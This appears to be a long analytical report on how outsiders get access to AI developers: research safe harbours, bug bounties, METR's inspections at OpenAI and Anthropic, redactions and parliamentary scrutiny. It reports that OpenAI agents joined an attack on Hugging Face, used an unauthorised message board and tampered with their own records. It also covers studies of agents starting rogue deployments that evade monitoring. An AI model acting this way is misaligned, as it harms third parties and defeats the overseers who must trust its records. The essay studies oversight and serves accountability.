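Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to take action against the researcher's account. This is harder to arrange because the company can't easily tell a researcher's attack from anyone else's. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance. Each body would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Alternatively, the company could run an appeals process, preferably with independent review, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

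One objection to both promises is that criminals would call themselves researchers. This objection is weak against the legal promise, because a court can look back at what someone did, and a person who sold an exploit gets no protection. It is stronger against the promise about accounts, because a company that sees an apparent attack has to act before anyone can judge the motive. Approving researchers in advance handles this better than hearing appeals afterwards, but a developer that picks only a few friendly universities would keep most of its control. Both promises make it safer for researchers to use the access they already have, but neither gives them deeper access.

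In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter backing the idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, OpenAI had extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope remained ambiguous. A follow-up paper in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, addressed how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

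HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws), lists both proposals among the recommendations behind its AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts these standard terms agrees not to sue good-faith AI researchers, gives them limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if a third party sues, according to HackerOne (2026). HackerOne named no adopters at the launch in January 2026. Adoption may also change less than it appears to, because HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lets each company decide which systems and flaws its programme covers.

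Under HackerOne's standard, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, reserves that decision to itself in its bounty rules of May 2026, as it did in 2024. It also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty and asks people to report them by email, so someone who studies jailbreaks gets no clear promise of protection.

OpenAI started a bounty for safety problems in March 2026, again excluding jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though it could hurt many people on a product with millions of users. OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private campaigns. Its *Bio bug bounty* requires researchers to apply, be selected and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so those most likely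 to find a serious biological risk may be the least free to discuss it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026) reports that OpenAI also chooses the members of its wider network of outside red-teamers and assigns their work, which for some amounts to five to ten hours a year.

OpenAI has adopted part of the legal safe harbour, and both companies promise some protection for conventional security research. Neither has accepted the central demand, that someone other than the company should judge whether a researcher acted in good faith.

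### What happened with social media

Researchers have depended on company portals for longer in social media than in AI, and two episodes at Facebook show how this can fail. In the first, Facebook gave academics studying misinformation a large dataset on the links people shared. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that its figures didn't match a report Facebook had just published. Facebook had left about half of its US users out of the dataset, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect.

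The missing half of the users differed from the rest, so leaving them out skewed the results in a way that losing a random half of so large a dataset would not have. If politically active users shared false stories at a rate of 4% and everyone else at 1%, the true average would be 2.5%, but a researcher using Facebook's data would report 4%. More data of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the error. Giglietto found it only because a second source was available for comparison.

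In the second episode, Facebook's parent company Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread. It did so in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The University of Michigan handles applications to use the replacement, the Meta Content Library, and most news organisations don't qualify. Longpre and colleagues propose a similar gatekeeping role for universities in AI, and cite Michigan's role in sharing Meta's data for research on the 2020 election as a model. But even when a university approves the applicants, the company still decides whether to keep the tool running.

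The EU has made some access compulsory. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. They can ask the company directly for data that is already public on the service. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. If they qualify, the coordinator sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator then decides.

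This second route opened only in October 2025, so it has a short record. The Commission has enforced the first route, but slowly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, partly for barring researchers from public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X has owed researchers this access since August 2023, so even if it keeps to the plan, the access will come almost three and a half years late. X is also contesting the fine, and the US government is joining the case on its side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

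Companies can also comply with the Act narrowly, because it never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to offer predefined, anonymised totals, which are of little use to anyone who needs to read the material itself. In a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the researcher Katrin Weller called Article 40 helpful but imperfect and said it was still unclear whether such rules had improved matters.

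Much of this also applies to AI. Anthropic's pilot offered anonymised totals too, and Anthropic could end it as easily as Meta ended CrowdTangle. Longpre and colleagues point out that a chatbot's replies, unlike many social media posts, aren't publicly visible. AI researchers are therefore worse off in one respect, because they have no second source like the one that exposed Facebook's error. If a developer accidentally left half its users out of a dataset, outsiders might never notice.

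Outside researchers can test an AI model more directly than they can test a social media platform. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times in different wording, or download an open model and examine its internals, but they can't rerun Facebook's news feed with different rules. A developer that withholds usage data therefore hides how people use its model much more effectively than it hides what the model can do.

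Article 40 now covers at least one chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns explains that ChatGPT received this label because it can search the web and the Act has no category for large AI services. The Act gives a newly designated company four months before these duties apply, so OpenAI's should begin in December 2026. The public-data route will probably yield little, since most conversations with ChatGPT are private, and researchers will have to go through the coordinator for the rest. OpenAI will probably object on grounds of privacy and trade secrets, and offer aggregate data instead. Researchers are also unlikely to get ChatGPT's weights this way, because Article 40 concerns the risks of a service, while the EU AI Act governs the underlying model.

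## Inspection on the developer's premises

Research programmes give outsiders what the developer has chosen to prepare for them. An evaluator who wants to see the underlying records usually has to visit the company. The developer decides when the visit takes place, which questions it covers and which employees are available to help. Its staff compile the records, and the evaluator studies them on site and takes away what the agreement allows.

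An on-site inspector can ask the person who built a dataset what is missing from it, which an API customer can't do. But the inspector gives up some freedom, because an API customer chooses the questions and the day of the test. METR carried out inspections at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and published the main terms of each.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI called in three investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

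The investigators had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did and in what order, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their own records. METR reports that OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The terms left out earlier incidents during training and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also left out OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent another attack, so the investigators could not study how well the company had responded.

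METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI kept the right to redact the published report. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, to protect its intellectual property. The private version contained more than 100.

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators then sent the company a private report with questions about how it had assembled the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up those questions and run more experiments. In their second report, the investigators noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

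The return visits improved the report. For example, the investigators had thought the label "PHASEONE" in the logs referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had stuck to its original plan, that mistake might have reached the published version. But each return visit depended on a new invitation.

Three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so each would have had to read roughly 72 a day. They instead handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigators needed more days or more people, and more logs wouldn't have solved this problem.

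They still learned much that API testing could never have revealed, because the evidence was in records of past runs. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. They also reconstructed the order of events and used the agents' chains of thought to document their reasons.

But the investigators couldn't explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Many of them came from two batches that started at different times, so a fixed time limit on each run doesn't easily account for it. The data also left out a small fraction of the activity connected with the attack. Although OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings for its own report, they didn't see that report before it came out and had no mandate to check its claims. No one can test an explanation of an agent's behaviour just by reading its transcript,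 which is one reason METR has asked to run the models involved when it investigates incidents.

The two return visits partly answer Representative Casar's complaint that the investigators had too little time. His complaint about the restricted dates is harder to answer, because an investigation that covered only the period from 26 June couldn't establish how the agents' use of message boards started or whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

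The investigators themselves are much more positive, calling the exercise an excellent precedent and OpenAI very forthcoming. In a footnote, though, METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

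Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been more critical. This kind of pressure is more likely to soften the wording than to change a count of agents, so the report is better evidence of what the agents did than of how responsibly OpenAI behaved.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second inspection, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help to build their successors, a developer could pull further ahead of the people who are supposed to check its work. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they put in roughly 140 working days, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time and more than seven times what the investigators spent on site at OpenAI. METR also interviewed about 15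 Anthropic employees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it was offered, which included measures from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. This let METR place models that Anthropic had never released on the same timeline as public ones.

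Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how they performed. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its AI, mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders know about the change because METR disclosed it.

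METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR added that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have been surprising.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks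 less than its rivals do.

Scores for unreleased models were among the most useful results of METR's access. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could explain the rise as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Adding the latest internal models also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (a report that accompanies a new model).

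METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

Staff impressions were a much weaker guide. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It doesn't necessarily contradict the overall estimate, because Anthropic still has to wait for training runs, however quickly its researchers write code. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would still take about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12). An evaluator who relied only on interviews could easily mistake the speedup in employees' own work for the overall speedup.

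### The evidence METR couldn't describe

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better training methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

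This leaves some conclusions with almost no visible support. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so a regulator who doubted the conclusion could not find the weak step in the argument.

Readers can see more, but not all, of the argument for the main estimate. Some of METR's analyses of the benchmarks gave a ratio as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR nevertheless judged 1.3 to be a plausible low figure and 2 the most likely one. Some of the evidence for that judgement was presumably redacted. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers who saw it, at both METR and Anthropic, were unsure what to make of it.

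Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up their research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions for the same reason, but conceded that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. The argument has merit, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing ways to accelerate it would make matters worse. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

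The argument applies to publication, however, and gives Anthropic much less reason to withhold the same evidence from a government body that can keep it secret.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report.

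The private report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

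The number matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy recognises "dramatic acceleration" only when Anthropic both observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and considers automation by AI a plausible cause.

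An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a much smaller gap than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was below the line, when the private report showed that it might already have crossed it. The public statement wasn't false, because it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which an overseer most needed to know.

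METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, and considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report, went further in November, concluding from the public assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That week, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

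An overseer without access to the private report would have had little chance of finding this difference in August. Finding it was the clearest benefit of the inspection, and it didn't require anyone to run a model.

Another METR review shows that a clean redaction statement can mean little. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report under older terms. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version.

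| | OpenAI incident | Anthropic misalignment review | Anthropic acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2026 | 26 August | 20 October | 5 November |
| Effort | Three people, six days on site | A relatively light review | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 agent messages and files | One internal report | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, about 15 interviews |
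| Developer's control over the text | Could redact non-public information | Could veto publication or redact anything | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | No important ones beyond those noted in the text | None | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but redacted none of it, whereas it removed most of the best evidence from the acceleration assessment. This is probably in large part because the assessment drew on training data and forecasts, and so contained more secrets than a short review of one document. Counting redactions would therefore make the shallower review look more open.

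### Evaluators who stay

METR's staff had already worked inside AI companies for longer than a few days. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production systems, but that METR hasn't verified this. Evaluators can't easily check whether a repair works after they have left.

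Embedded evaluation is meant to be more continuous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to it in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the developer was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents.

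Embedding an evaluator could close a gap that both of METR's inspections left open. The investigators at OpenAI arrived more than two weeks after the period they were studying had ended, and had to reconstruct events from whatever the company had saved. An embedded evaluator might see a warning before an incident happened, or notice that staff had raised an objection and been overruled. The evaluator could also learn which records exist, and so know what to ask for.

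Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

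Anthropic next announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It said it was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

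EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The November assessment shows how much a company can remove without a veto.

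Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. "Employee-like access" is too vague, because employees of the same company can have very different access. A researcher who designs training runs will know things that a colleague in sales doesn't. A useful agreement would specify which systems and records the evaluators can use, which meetings they can attend, and what happens when the company refuses a request.

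Access also isn't enough by itself. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. METR's acceleration assessment is hard to repeat. Another team could rerun the benchmark analysis if it had the scores, but it couldn't repeat the overall judgement without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

### Depth and dependence

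Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator will find it hard to be operationally independent. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment, works in its offices, and needs its staff to explain unfamiliar data.

The evaluator also depends on being invited back. If each visit leads to another with probability p, the expected number of further visits is p/(1 − p), which is nine when p is 90% and four when p is 80%. An evaluator whose blunt report lowered p from 90% to 80% would lose more than half its expected future visits, so it would have a strong reason to soften its reports even if it didn't fear an outright ban.

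METR has acknowledged this about its own position, both in the footnote in its OpenAI report and in the Anthropic assessment, where it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures help readers judge the risk but don't remove the incentive.

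Both inspections nevertheless produced findings that were unwelcome or at least awkward for the host. METR published the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates, reported that the company had dropped a check, and complained that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. An evaluator that only repeated Anthropic's views would have done none of these things. Once a developer such as Anthropic has publicly promised to host evaluators, it also can't send them home without people asking why.

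Less access wouldn't make an evaluator independent either. The reviewers who worked from a single Anthropic document depended entirely on what the company chose to write in it, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. METR's larger team could at least compare the company's statements with its data.

So deeper access is worth having, even from a developer that can withdraw it. But overseers should be more cautious about an embedded evaluator's reassurances than about its criticisms, because only the reassurances are in the developer's interest. They should also give more weight to an evaluator that can't lose its access for writing a harsh report. A developer could provide that protection by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, without revealing any more of its secrets.

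## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish or pass on

An evaluator who has worked inside a developer becomes a source of information for people who haven't. METR accepted limits on what it may repeat in exchange for access to Anthropic, so a regulator or legislator who wants to know what METR saw there depends on what those limits allow.

Contracts restrict evaluators in different ways. A confidentiality clause stops the evaluator from repeating what the developer hasn't made public. A right of redaction lets the developer remove passages from a report, and a right of prior approval lets it block the report's publication altogether.

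Confidentiality also restricts what an evaluator's staff can say in conversation. Under rules METR described in February 2026, it sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and gives unreleased models animal codenames, which staff use even when both people know which model they mean. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, so most of METR's staff never see them. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that even confirming that it lacks access to something reveals information. They may repeat specific published findings about a company but should avoid sweeping remarks such as "no lab can do this yet".

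These precautions are sensible for an organisation that several rival companies trust with their secrets. But a METR researcher will tell a legislator's adviser much less than the researcher knows, so outsiders have to rely on the published report for nearly everything they learn.

### How METR's terms changed

METR used to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. It negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

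Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask permission. It made only minor edits in response.

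No company could veto the public report, but until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw and be left out of the report, and METR would tell nobody. Companies received the private reports before giving that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings and then withdrawn.

Silent withdrawal can distort the results of a study like this. Suppose ten companies take part and the evaluator finds serious problems at three. If two of those three withdraw, readers will see one bad result among eight companies (12.5%) instead of three among ten (30%). Readers of METR's report know that four companies finished, but they don't know whether any others started and then withdrew.

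The companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that this judgment was subjective and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes held back unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

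METR gave its relationships with the companies as part of its explanation for dropping claims it couldn't defend. Any careful publisher drops such claims, but concern for those relationships could lead METR to drop weak criticism of a company and keep equally weak praise. The lack of comparisons between the companies may matter more. A regulator with few inspectors would want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring, and METR had seen non-public evidence from all of them.

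METR stood by its conclusions but said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

In October 2026 METR published its approach to risk assessment, which it followed in its two November reports on Anthropic. Under this approach, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

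Older contracts continued alongside the new terms. Anthropic could still veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though METR had published a report five months earlier that no company could veto. The reviewers had started work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but didn't change any conclusions, and they expected different terms in future.

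### Reading a redaction statement

A redaction statement is most useful when it shows that something important is missing. METR disclosed how much Anthropic had removed from the November assessment, so outsiders could ask for the missing evidence, and a parliamentary committee did so three weeks later.

In May, METR told readers that companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from removals it had marked. A reader who found one of its claims thinly supported still couldn't tell whether METR had little evidence for it or a company had removed some of the supporting detail.

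Evaluators also can't always explain what has been redacted. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. For example, if an evaluator writes that a company removed a graph of falling training costs, rivals learn that the costs fell.

Readers then have to decide how far to trust the evaluator's judgement. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. This is a reasonable reading, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

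An evaluator's wish to keep its access can make its "safe" verdicts less credible without weakening its "dangerous" ones. Suppose an evaluator interprets the evidence correctly nine times in ten, and a reader starts with even odds that a model is safe. If the evaluator reports honestly, the reader should be 90% confident in either verdict. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the evaluator would call any model safe to keep its access. A safe model then gets a "safe" verdict 95% of the time, and a dangerous model gets one 55% of the time. A reader who sees "safe" should be only about 63% confident that the model is safe (0.95 divided by 1.5). A "dangerous" verdict still justifies 90% confidence, because only an honest evaluator would give it.

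In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that readers would depend much less on the evaluator's motives if they could see the evidence. Cotra thinks the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on verdicts. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and the companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to form their own view on the difficult judgements, though they will still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

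Cotra accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible, but thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close, even though METR didn't publish its code or the prompts it used for the analysis. Cotra, one of the investigators, thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as Cotra could. Readers of the acceleration assessment METR published six weeks after the essay were not in that position.

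### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

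The positions were changing quickly. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites the Reuters account that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it insists on approving reports from new firms until those firms know its models better. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

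Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but the companies' replies confirm much of it. Anthropic acknowledged a right to approve some reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but Anthropic could send corrections and let the evaluator decide whether to accept them. The policy also gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators who have the least experience of standing up to it.

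Anthropic kept the promise in a narrow sense in METR's case. Amodei had spoken of "key findings", and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the promise didn't cover the evidence behind them. A developer can therefore give an evaluator editorial independence and still prevent readers from checking its conclusions.

Some companies may already accept looser terms. Stan reports that Reuters saw a contract, in use by developers, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

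### The case for keeping secrets

The companies have a serious argument for redaction. Developers spend heavily to learn which training methods work, and they can't take that information back once a competitor has read it. Anthropic says that some of its safety-related information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. A rule that forced evaluators to publish everything would also put developers that give evaluators access at a disadvantage, because competitors that refuse access could read those developers' secrets without revealing their own.

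Evaluators can pass on secrets without publishing anything. Reuters reports that companies worry about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. METR's codenames and restricted files reduce the risk of an accidental leak, but a researcher who learns that an expensive training method failed at one company will still know that when working at the next. Even a sceptical question about the second company's plans could reveal the failure.

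Redaction may also let evaluators see more. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. If METR could have published whatever it saw, Anthropic would presumably have shown it only what the company was ready to make public. METR would then have based its judgement on weaker evidence, and readers would have learned no more than they did.

This is a good reason to allow redactions, but it doesn't settle who should decide on them. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. An estimate of how much AI speeds up a company's research, for example, is both valuable to competitors and central to the risk. Under METR's terms, Anthropic decides how to classify such an estimate, and nobody independent checks whether publishing it would help a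 rival.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic used its power in good faith. It let METR publish the awkward difference between the company's public and private estimates of its own acceleration, which Brinsa considered more newsworthy than the acceleration itself. A company redacting mainly to protect its reputation would probably have removed that passage first. This makes Anthropic's explanation more believable, though it doesn't show that every cut was necessary.

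Secrecy can also slow safety work. Cotra points out that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents. Those documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it. Evaluators could therefore ask companies to publish details of their monitoring by default and to give specific reasons for anything they withhold. For some evidence, there would still be good reasons both to publish and to withhold.

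The other precautions under discussion also have drawbacks. Reuters reports that company employees might watch embedded evaluators at work, and that evaluators might be limited to one company at a time. Employees who watched the evaluators could discourage other staff from speaking frankly, and would learn what the evaluators were looking for. With a one-company limit, METR would have needed a separate team at each of the four companies in its May report, and no researcher could have compared two companies directly.

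### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete version of METR's acceleration assessment. The company had until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

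On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted material. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, explained why in a letter that Parliament has published, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

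White gave the same reason for all the redactions. A separate explanation for each one, even without the underlying figures, would have helped the committee work out whether Anthropic had removed training methods, forecasts or only METR's reasoning about them.

The letter also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Its agreement makes it unlikely that METR badly misread the company's data, but it isn't independent confirmation. It also isn't clearly an admission against Anthropic's interests, because rapid progress may appeal to investors even though it worries legislators.

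White called the findings serious and told the committee that Amodei wants AI legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Parliament would need a way to measure that speed before it could enforce a limit. Anthropic was therefore withholding some of the best evidence on how to write the law it was recommending.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the report on a confidential basis by 11 December. He recognised that Anthropic had a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it could still show the material to a parliamentary committee in private. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

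Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse. White explained in the letter why competitors shouldn't see the evidence, but the committee isn't a competitor. Anthropic had already shown the material to METR, which also works with Anthropic's rivals, so the company evidently believes some outsiders can keep it secret.

Anthropic could reply that METR is better equipped than the committee to handle the report. METR restricts files to the people working on a project, whereas a committee has members from several parties, plus clerks and advisers. A politician can also gain attention by revealing something alarming, and the committee would need expert help to interpret ambiguous evidence. These are reasons to control how the committee reads the report, but they don't justify refusing to let anyone read it on the committee's behalf.

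### Between publication and silence

Developers and evaluators have several options short of publishing everything.

| Option | What outsiders would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of redactions with a reason for each | A way to challenge the least convincing cuts | A precise description can reveal the secret |
| Ranges or ratios in place of exact figures | The rough size of an effect | Nobody can repeat the calculation |
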